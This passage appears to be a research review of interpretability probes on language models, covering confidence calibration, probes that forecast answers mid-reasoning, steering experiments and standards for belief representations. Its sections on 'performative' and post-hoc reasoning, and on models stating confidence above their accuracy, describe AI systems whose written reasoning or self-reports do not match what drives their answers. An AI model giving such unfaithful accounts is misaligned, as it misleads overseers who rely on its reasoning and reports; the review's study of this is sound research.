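The researchers trained probes at all 36 layers, at seven points in the text, and with three ways of combining the hidden states of different tokens. They chose a probe that reads layer 21 up to the end of the reasoning, before the final answer, and uses how the activations vary together from token to token. On 3,020 test answers, ten for each of 302 questions, it had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.756 and 0.758. The stated probabilities were close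 to calibrated below 50% and much too high above it. Answers with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with a stated probability of 75% were right 44% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the probe recovers a well-calibrated confidence, which the model overstates in words. They call this overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

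### Where the calibration comes from

The nearly equal AUCs suggest a simpler explanation. The probe and the stated probabilities rank right and wrong answers about equally well, but they assign different probabilities to the same place in the ranking. The probe was trained on thousands of marked answers with a loss that pushes its output towards the frequency of correct ones. According to the paper's appendix, this is why the probe is calibrated. The stated probabilities were not corrected in this way on these answers.

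Isotonic regression on the training answers could correct the model's stated probabilities, replacing a stated 93% with something like 70% and a stated 75% with something like 44%. If the corrected probabilities also had an error of about 0.044 on the test questions, training on marked answers would be enough to explain the probe's advantage, and there would be no need to suppose that the model had a calibrated confidence it failed to express. The researchers don't report this baseline for forecasting, so we can't tell from their result which explanation is right.

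Another of their findings supports the simpler explanation. Probes that combined tokens by attention separated right from wrong answers well but were persistently overconfident, although they were trained on the same hidden states and correctness labels. So training a probe on the hidden states doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities, which also depend on the probe's design. The choice of probe may also have improved the reported results a little, since the appendix justifies it by results on the same 302 test questions.

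The researchers found larger gaps in two general-purpose models, again without recalibrating the stated probabilities. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the calibration error was 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for the stated probability. In GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.102 for the probe and 0.255 for the stated probability. The probe for GLM-4.5-Air also had the higher AUC, 0.783 against 0.691, and it kept a clear lead after the researchers excluded runs in which the model had already written a probability during its reasoning. Recalibration keeps the order of the scores, so it couldn't have closed the AUC gap, which means that the probe for this model used information that the stated probability left out.

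For maths, they did run the missing baseline, training Qwen3-8B with a method meant to improve its stated confidence. They also fitted a probe to its answers on one set of problems, then tested the probe and the stated confidence on 580 answers to competition problems. The probe was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. But its probabilities were less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.143 against 0.125 for the recalibrated stated confidence.

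Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, ran the baseline on factual questions. They trained a logistic probe on Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and fitted isotonic regression to the model's stated confidence on the same dataset. Then they applied both, unchanged, to three other sets:

| Calibration error | TriviaQA | Average of three other sets |
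|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.056 |

Recalibration removes the probe's entire advantage on TriviaQA but only about half of it on the other sets. The model answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% to 44% of those in the other sets, and it remained confident on the harder ones. Recalibration adjusts only the stated probability, so if a model states 90% for nearly every answer, recalibration can turn 90% into 75%, but it will do so on the hard questions too. The probe gave lower probabilities on the harder sets without any newly graded answers, so it must have picked up some sign of difficulty that the stated probability didn't reflect.

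A fair comparison can also favor the model's output over the probe. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), two probes had calibration errors of 0.141 and 0.125 before recalibration, close to the 0.130 of the best output-based measure. Recalibration reduced the probes' errors to 0.072 and 0.039, but the output-based measures generally had even lower errors. Almost any score can reach a low calibration error on familiar questions, given enough answers marked right or wrong, so a low error is poor evidence of hidden self-knowledge. Better ranking of right answers above wrong ones, or calibration that holds when the questions change, is much stronger evidence that the hidden states contribute something.

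### Hard questions and wrong answers

These probes may predict correctness while doing little to check the answer. If a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, a probe that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones can be well calibrated and have a high AUC, but it is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

Xi and colleagues found that their probe mostly works this way. When they compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, no better than counting how often each answer came up. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe probability was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. The probe in *Inside-Out* ranked answers to the same question well, but it read the answer itself, whereas Xi and colleagues' probe reads the hidden state just before the answer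 begins.

The probe also missed mistakes that the model makes consistently. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question four times, with the options in a different order each time. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average 67% chance of being right. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia would be making this kind of mistake.

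The forecasting probe may rely on a similar shortcut. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the articles contain a plausible answer. Probes that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUC of about 0.76.

If a probe mostly measures difficulty, another model's hidden states might predict correctness just as well. Ashuach and colleagues tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether another would answer the same questions correctly. In maths, the other model's hidden states worked as well as the answering model's own. On factual questions, this was true for two of the three models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar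 result for language models trained to predict correctness. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right.

This could happen because models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so they looked separately at the questions where only one model was right. On these, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% in factual tasks and none in maths. They attribute the factual advantage to information about whether the model has retrieved the fact from its own memory, which another model could not access.

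The comparison handicaps the borrowed probe, because anything it learned from the other model's own success misleads it on exactly these questions. The 5% may therefore be too high. But the same handicap applied in maths, where no advantage appeared, so the factual result is probably at least partly real. If so, a correctness probe's 70% is mostly an estimate of how hard the question is for models in general, and only a small part of it is specific to this model.

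### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Even if the hidden states contain a good estimate of accuracy, the model may not use it when stating its confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared how three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent accuracy and stated confidence. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They trained another linear probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions, and the confidence probe up to 85%.

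The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). This is weak evidence that the probes measure different things, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Probes with perpendicular weight vectors can even produce identical scores, for example if two numbers in the hidden state are always equal and each probe reads a different one.

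Miao and Ungar addressed this by finding and erasing ten directions that predict accuracy, which would remove both numbers in that example. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they erased ten directions that predict confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. So the two sets of directions are largely, but not entirely, separate in this model.

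The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar took the average difference between hidden states with high and low stated confidence, did the same for accuracy, and compared the two directions. The similarity between the directions reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asked for the rating first, and they describe taking the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must therefore come from the instructions or from whatever the model computes in preparation.

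To test whether the confidence direction affects the model's stated confidence, the researchers added a multiple of the direction to the model's hidden states while it generated its rating. On maths problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with strong downward steering and 99% with strong upward steering. A direction computed from maths problems also worked on trivia and general-knowledge questions.

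They then used the accuracy probe to decide how strongly to push the model on each question. If the probe predicted 40% accuracy, they chose the strength that would make the model state 40% confidence on average. On maths problems, this reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B.

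Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to report it. The steering results show that the confidence direction controls the stated number, but not that the model has a calibrated estimate of its own, because the target came from a probe that the researchers had fitted to marked answers and then recalibrated with isotonic regression. The same method could make the model state a number from any other source, such as a second model's forecast. Miao and Ungar also don't compare steering with recalibrating the stated percentages directly, a baseline that the forecasting study also lacks.

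Training can make a similar correction permanent. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence in Qwen3-14B's written answers with their probe's probability and fine-tuned the model's base version on the edited answers. The calibration error of stated confidence on the three unfamiliar sets fell from 0.542 to 0.113. When they used the model's measured success rate on each training question instead, the error fell only to 0.227, although these labels were more accurate. They suggest that the probe's labels are easier to learn because they depend only on what the hidden states contain, while measured success rates also vary in ways that the model can only memorise. If so, the model can learn to state the probe's estimate, but this doesn't mean that its stated confidence was an attempt to report that estimate before training.

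### One answer or a hundred

These studies use two different targets. The forecasting probe predicts whether one particular answer is right, while Miao and Ungar's predicts how often the model is right over many attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call these response calibration and capability calibration. Suppose that a model names the capital of Australia 100 times and says "Canberra" in 60 runs and "Sydney" in 40. The ideal values are:

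| Target | After "Canberra" | After "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether this answer is right | 100% | 0% |
| How often the model is right | 60% | 60% |
| How often the model gives this answer | 60% | 40% |

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time but this time wrongly answers "Sydney", a probe that gives 60% has estimated the model's success rate exactly, even though it is badly wrong about this answer. The success rate is more useful for deciding whether to try again. At 60%, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, which can't be calculated from a verdict on a single answer.

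Yang and colleagues show how the two losses are related. If $s$ is the probability that a probe gives, $\mu$ is the success rate, and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then for a probe that reads only the question,

$$E[(s-c)^2]=(s-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu)$$

The left side is the expected Brier score against single answers, and the first term on the right is the Brier score against the success rate. With $s=\mu=0.6$, the score is 0.24 against single answers and 0 against the success rate. A probe can therefore score much worse against single answers merely because the model's answers vary.

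The last term doesn't depend on $s$, so both scores are lowest at $s=\mu$. A probe that reads only the question should learn to output 60% from either kind of label, and single answers are noisier labels for the same number. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that probes trained on success rates from 10 samples per question did about as well as those trained on 100. The two targets give different probabilities only when the probe also reads something from the particular run, such as its reasoning or its answer. That extra information seems to help, since *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that probes on hidden states from after the answer were better calibrated in most layers than probes on hidden states from before it.

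Yang and colleagues tested three models on seven datasets, estimating each success rate from 100 samples. Unlike the forecasting study, they recalibrated the stated confidence on the questions used to train the probe. They report Brier scores as their main results and calibration error in an appendix. The probe beat recalibrated stated confidence in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset by Brier score, but lost to it in 14 by calibration error.

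On competition maths, Olmo-3-7B's recalibrated stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.007 against 0.022) but a worse Brier score (0.050 against 0.037). Its rank correlation with the true success rates was only 0.16, compared with 0.65 for the probe. The model solves about 90% of these problems, so it can achieve a low calibration error by stating roughly 90% every time, whereas the Brier score also improves when the estimates distinguish easier problems from harder ones.

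For gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the three models, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower (better) Brier score than the probe on six datasets and tied on the seventh. The model was prompted to reason about its uncertainty before stating a number, while the probe read only the question, so the stated number could draw on more computation. Still, the result shows that hidden states are not always a better guide to reliability than stated confidence.

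The probes' estimates also depended heavily on which questions they were trained on. One probe was trained on gpt-oss-20b's success rates in competition maths, where the model is right about 96% of the time. It had a Brier score of 0.80 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that the model answers correctly about 4% of the time. Random guesses would have scored 0.30. A score of 0.80 means the probe typically gave the model around a 90% probability of being right on these questions. A probe trained on TriviaQA, using the same model and hidden states, scored 0.09 on SimpleQA.

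## Probes that predict the final answer during reasoning

Other probes predict which answer the model will give, instead of whether its answer is right. Researchers use them on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The probe takes the hidden states from the first part of the reasoning and predicts the final answer. A correct prediction after a few sentences does not by itself show that the answer was already settled and that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on it.

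To train such a probe, a researcher lets the model finish its reasoning on many questions and records each final answer, right or wrong. The researcher then cuts the reasoning at many points and trains the probe to predict the recorded answer from the hidden states before the cut. The probe's probability for an answer estimates how likely the model is to eventually give that answer.

Forced answering measures what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning now. The researcher cuts off the reasoning at the same point, adds text that ends the reasoning and begins an answer, such as "The answer is", and records the model's own probabilities for the answer options.

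The probability that a model would give an answer if stopped partway through its reasoning can differ a lot from the probability that it will give that answer at the end. Suppose a model has to say whether Sydney or Canberra is Australia's capital, and halfway through its reasoning it has written only about Sydney's size and fame. If stopped there, it might answer "Sydney" with a probability of 90%. But in 70% of the possible continuations, it might recall that Australia built Canberra to be the capital and answer "Canberra". A perfect forecast of its final answer would give "Sydney" 30%. Both probabilities are correct, but they are about what the model would answer, not whether Sydney is the capital.

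### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared the two methods on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions, each with four options, came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A third method used only the text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option it seemed to be heading for, or "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour one.

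Linear probes on single tokens failed. On R1's MMLU responses, the best one predicted the final answer 32% of the time, averaged over all positions, and guessing would give about 28%. An attention probe scored 88%. It computes a weighted average of all the hidden states so far and classifies the result. In its simplest form,

$$q(\text{answer}\mid h_1,\dots,h_t)=\text{softmax}\Big(V\sum_{s\le t}a_s h_s\Big),\qquad a_s=\frac{e^{u\cdot h_s}}{\sum_{r\le t}e^{u\cdot h_r}}$$

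where training fits the vector $u$, which sets the weights, and the matrix $V$, which scores the options. Such a probe can give most of the weight to a few informative tokens, wherever they are. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. This is a weak check on whether the probe solves the questions itself, because no probe, however capable, could predict random labels for new questions.

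A forum post, *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, reports a similar failure with Gemma 3 27B. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of the reasoning, which averaged 260 tokens, and matched the model's accuracy only in the last ten. The post suggests that the model computes its answer very late. But attention probes succeeded on R1, so the information may be available earlier at other tokens. The post's probes were also trained on only 500 questions, with about 5,000 numbers in each hidden state, and they were trained to predict the correct answer rather than the model's answer.

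On MMLU, the attention probe and forced answering both predicted R1's final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA, all three began with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rises over the course of the reasoning:

| Model and questions | Probe compared with text reader | Forced answer compared with text reader |
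|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the probe's accuracy rises steadily by 0.1 over the whole reasoning and the reader's by 0.5, the measure is 0.4. R1's 0.012 on GPQA therefore means that the probe and the reader improved at nearly the same rate, but their accuracies could still differ. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout would score zero.

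The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

But an early forecast can succeed even if R1 has not committed to an answer. If R1 answers most recall questions correctly, anyone who knows the answers can predict most of its choices from the questions alone. The text reader was told not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so part of the gap comes from those instructions. Forced answering is better evidence because it shows that R1 itself can produce the answer at that point, though R1 may not have settled on it.

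The probe's confidence is related to how often R1 reconsiders in its response. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These responses contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations and corrections per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Part of this difference may follow from how the groups were defined, since a response in which R1 reconsiders will often include a drop in the probe's confidence. Reconsiderations were also about twice as common after a shift in the probe's forecast when R1 answered MMLU questions, but not when it answered GPQA questions, and the results changed with the length of the time window.

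Even if the forecasts are not beliefs, they can be used to stop reasoning early. Once the probe's probability for one option passes a threshold, a program can stop the reasoning and take that option as the answer. With a threshold of 95%, this kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. The paper's headline figures, for similar accuracy, are savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA. Early stopping depends on the forecasts being calibrated. The forecasts for R1 were calibrated on both datasets, but those for GPT-OSS were overconfident on GPQA, perhaps because the researchers had trained the probe only on MMLU.

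### The word about to be written

A model often writes several candidate answers during its reasoning before it gives a final one. Just before the model writes a candidate, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that candidate. A probe for the final answer can therefore succeed merely because the model is about to write that answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used a probe to predict Qwen3.5-4B's final answers to artificial logic puzzles. Sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time, about as often as guessing. Its accuracy rose to 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after.

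To separate the two explanations, they trained two probes of the same kind on the same hidden states, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and the other to predict its final answer. They used the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and only where it hadn't yet named the right one. The two targets therefore always differed. On 353 such positions, all from runs that ended correctly, the results were:

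| Target | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Next candidate named | 0.966 | 0.234 |
| Final answer | 0.221 | 0.186 |

The guessing rates differ because the next candidate is never the right answer. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer succeeds with probability $1/K$, but a guess at the next candidate can exclude one option, so it succeeds with probability $1/(K-1)$. Subtracting the guessing rates gives a gap of (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.58.

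The probe may have missed the final answer because it was too weak, so the researchers tested it by adding an artificial signal for the right candidate to the hidden states. The probe's accuracy rose to 0.975 with the full signal and to 0.317 with a tenth of it. The original hidden states therefore probably don't contain a moderately strong signal of the same form, but the model could represent its final answer in some other way.

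Each probe learned only its own target, so these numbers don't show that a probe for the final answer would pick the wrong candidate. The models may also not have worked out the answer yet, since Llama did no better than guessing when it had to answer the puzzles without reasoning. The result therefore doesn't contradict the early forecasts for recall questions, but it does show that a high score just before the model names its answer is poor evidence that the model had decided earlier.

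Han and colleagues also report a counterexample to their own result. They ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before replying. They tested an attention probe over all the tokens so far at every position where the next option letter differed from the final answer. At layer 22, the probe's accuracy exceeded the baseline of always choosing the most common letter by 0.230 for the next letter and by 0.628 for the final answer. Even before any option letter had appeared in the reasoning, the final-answer probe exceeded its baseline by 0.402, so the next letter can't explain most of its success.

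On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe chose the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. Someone who knew only the correct answers couldn't have made these forecasts. However, the figures include late positions in the reasoning, where a reader might also have predicted the model's answer from the text.

The researchers say they don't know what reversed the order, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed together. They tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both tasks with one method, but the probes for the next candidate failed to learn on the puzzles. They note that a probe's failure to learn isn't evidence that the information is missing. They also don't claim that hidden states contain no final answer before the model writes it.

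They didn't establish how the next name affects the decision either. In an exploratory test on the puzzles, they replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the one before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without replacement. This suggests that the next name has little influence on the final answer, but the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

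### Stopping the model partway

Forced answering needs no trained probe and can follow an answer sentence by sentence. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used it after every sentence of three models' reasoning on maths, logic and science questions. Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest gain the commitment boundary. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

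Before this boundary, the models often had no confident answer, but sometimes they confidently gave one that they later dropped. In gpt-oss-20b, these temporary answers had an average probability of 0.69. A confident forced answer can therefore differ from the model's final answer, as in the Sydney example.

In this study, the boundary's position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions, whereas difficulty made a large difference in *Reasoning Theater*. The results may differ because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, for which the earliest forecasts would probably succeed.

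They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. To test this with gpt-oss-20b, they altered some of the numbers in its reasoning on competition maths problems. Altering 20% of the numbers after the boundary left the answer unchanged in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers in the text up to the boundary and removed the rest. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 72% and 27%. The later text therefore matters less, but altering half its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the model evidently uses it to some extent, even in runs where leaving it out would make no difference.

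Addition problems show a very different pattern. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at successive stages of training. On 100 sums of two-digit and four-digit numbers, the fully trained version was right 98% of the time without reasoning, 17% when stopped two-thirds of the way through its own reasoning, and 95% after the complete reasoning.

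The model didn't necessarily lose the answer in between. As Dalton points out, someone who interrupts a calculation may get an intermediate result, such as the sum of one column. Forced answers of this kind can't be good forecasts, because they change in a predictable way, as the logit lens's probabilities do. *Reasoning Theater* reports a milder case, in which the accuracy of forced answers from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of R1 dropped in the second half of the reasoning, although the probes' accuracy kept rising.

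On four-digit and six-digit sums, Dalton counted an answer as stable only if it was correct at that point and at every later one, so a run that settled early on a wrong answer never counted as stable. Halfway through the reasoning, between 0% and 19% of runs had a stable answer, depending on which versions of the model wrote and continued the reasoning. At 80%, the range was 0% to 44%. Dalton concludes that information can be decodable early while the model's own preference for an answer settles only near the end.

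The study supports this only in part, because its probes found information about carries but not the answer itself. At the end of the prompt, linear probes detected whether a column had a carry with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 55% to 57% for always choosing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, their accuracy had fallen to between 57% and 61%. Probes for the digits of the answer did worse than always choosing the most common digit, even at the end of the prompt. The model could usually give the correct sum at once from that point, so it used something to produce the digits that a linear probe on a single token didn't find.

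### Steering the answer before and during the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether an early signal affects the final answer by changing that signal in five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. At the last token before the reasoning, the researchers averaged the hidden states of runs that ended in "yes" and subtracted the average for runs that ended in "no". This direction predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It predicted least well on logic problems (AUC 0.69 to 0.88), where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most.

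The researchers then added a multiple of this direction to the hidden state at every token the model generated. This often flipped the answer, and more often than adding random directions of the same length did. Sometimes the reasoning changed to match the new answer. One model, steered towards "yes" on a question about sport, wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times, the model stated correct premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

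This shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future experiments stop steering before the final answer. The false claim about Messi shows that steering can also change the reasoning, but the steering was still altering the hidden states during that reasoning. A test of whether the early signal is enough would change only the hidden states from before the reasoning.

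Other results suggest the early answers are available but not final. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. But when they inserted misleading reasoning into questions about anachronisms, 52% to 78% of answers changed, even though the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly.

Steering also failed in GPT-OSS 20B, the only model tested that had special training in reasoning. It flipped hardly any more answers than random directions did, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. So even when a probe accurately predicts the answer before the reasoning begins, its direction may not control the answer.

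### When two readouts agree

Each method has its own weakness, so checking whether several agree might help show when a model commits to an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared methods in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine models and seven sets of questions. They counted a model as committed at a given step if the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30%. On average, this measure agreed on 61.9% of steps with whether the answer had already appeared in the text.

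Li and colleagues checked the lens against Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a different prompt and has the model put its content into words. Over 8,864 steps, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the lens did not. The lens found an answer that Patchscopes missed on only 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at the final layer, so Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is a conservative measure of whether the model has committed to an answer.

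The middle-layer figures are consistent with the lens never detecting the answer. If Patchscopes detected it on 24.4% of steps and the lens on none, the two would agree on the other 75.6%, and the lens would never detect it when Patchscopes didn't. A lens that misses the answer may also make the model appear to commit to it later than it did, which matters when researchers want to measure that timing.

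The logit lens also agreed with a tuned lens on at least 99.2% of steps, but both use the model's unembedding and may miss the same things. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out an inequality showing that an expression was at least 16, while the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability was 1.00 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum value is 16. The researchers suggest that in such cases the lens may detect the answer's word instead of knowledge of the solution. This is close to the problem Han and colleagues describe, and a second lens with the same bias towards words would agree with the first.

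Li and colleagues also removed the direction for the answer's word from the hidden states. In one model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 11 of 20 cases. But removing that direction can make the word hard to produce whether or not the model has already selected it, and some altered outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of the word.

Agreement between two methods shows that they respond to something in common, which could be a belief, the next word or the ease of the question. A different language model that saw only an easy recall question would often agree with both R1's probe and its forced answer, without measuring R1's beliefs. The lens and Patchscopes were also both used to look for the correct answer, so if the model had already committed to a wrong one, they could agree that it hadn't committed to any answer.

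Agreement on an answer also doesn't show how strongly a model believes it. If a probe gives option B a probability of 55% and a forced answer gives it 95%, both favor B, but the two probabilities would be very different credences.

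## Tests for calling a probe's output a belief

A forecast of what a model will answer can be right without being the model's belief, even if a second method agrees with it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling something inside a model belief-like:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects that the model should know about.
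- Coherence: they roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, and rewording a claim doesn't change them.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on them to produce its output, in the way that a belief guides action.

All four tests can be met to different degrees. Accuracy matters because beliefs should help explain why a model does well, and mostly false beliefs couldn't. The accuracy test applies only to settled questions, just as someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but doesn't assume the same about monetary policy. Coherence matters because a probe that assigns 90% to "seven is larger than two" and 40% to "two is smaller than seven" hasn't detected one consistent opinion about the two numbers.

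Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. Researchers want to apply a probe to questions whose answers they don't know, so it has to work on subjects outside its training data. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth differently for each subject. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), shows why use matters with the example of someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his original, mistaken predictions. Similarly, training makes a probe's predictions accurate regardless of how the model uses the same information.

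### Accurate probes that fail on "not"

A probe can meet one requirement and fail another. In a 2023 study, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks for accuracy alone, using hidden states for labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and so on. The probes also did well on subjects outside their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt them for LLaMA 30B, with similar success, and then tested them on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." These are the accuracies at three late layers:

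| Test statements | Negations in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | None | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | Companies only | 53–60% |
| Statements about companies | None | 72–77% |
| Negated statements about companies | None | 43–56% |
| Negated statements about companies | Scientific facts only | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18% on the negated facts (100% minus 82%), so these probes seem to have partly accounted for it. But they did badly even after training on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies. They had probably learned something that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not".

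More varied training data may fix this failure. Dies and colleagues, for example, used data with nearly equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in their belief-stability study. The wider problem is that researchers can label only settled claims. The true ones are usually also easy to verify online and accepted by most scientists, so a probe for either property could score just as well as a probe for truth.

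Herrmann and Levinstein also cite some evidence against uniformity, a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated versions. They call this evidence weak and note that better methods might find a more complicated code that works across subjects.

### Training a probe on coherence alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes/no question into two texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no". It subtracts the average hidden state of the "yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the last word alone shouldn't tell them apart. If the probe gives the two texts probabilities $p$ and $p'$ of being true,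 training minimises the average of

$$(p+p'-1)^2+\min(p,p')^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as they should for a claim and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 50%, so the second term penalizes it unless one of the two probabilities is near zero. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for $p=0.9$ and $p'=0.2$, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

Swapping $p$ and $p'$ leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine whether a high probe output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations and reported the more accurate one, so a CCS probe's reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

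Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs (adjusted to balance the two answers) and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt cut the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So in that model the probe was detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give.

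Even when CCS finds the truth, its probabilities are poor candidates for the model's credences. Suppose a model had a credence of 30% that Sydney is the capital. A probe that gave 30% to the claim and 70% to its negation would have a loss of 0.09, but one that gave 1% and 99% would have a loss of 0.0001. Training pushes the probe towards extreme numbers however confident the model is, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, so at best the probe could show which side the model favours.

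### Other features that flip

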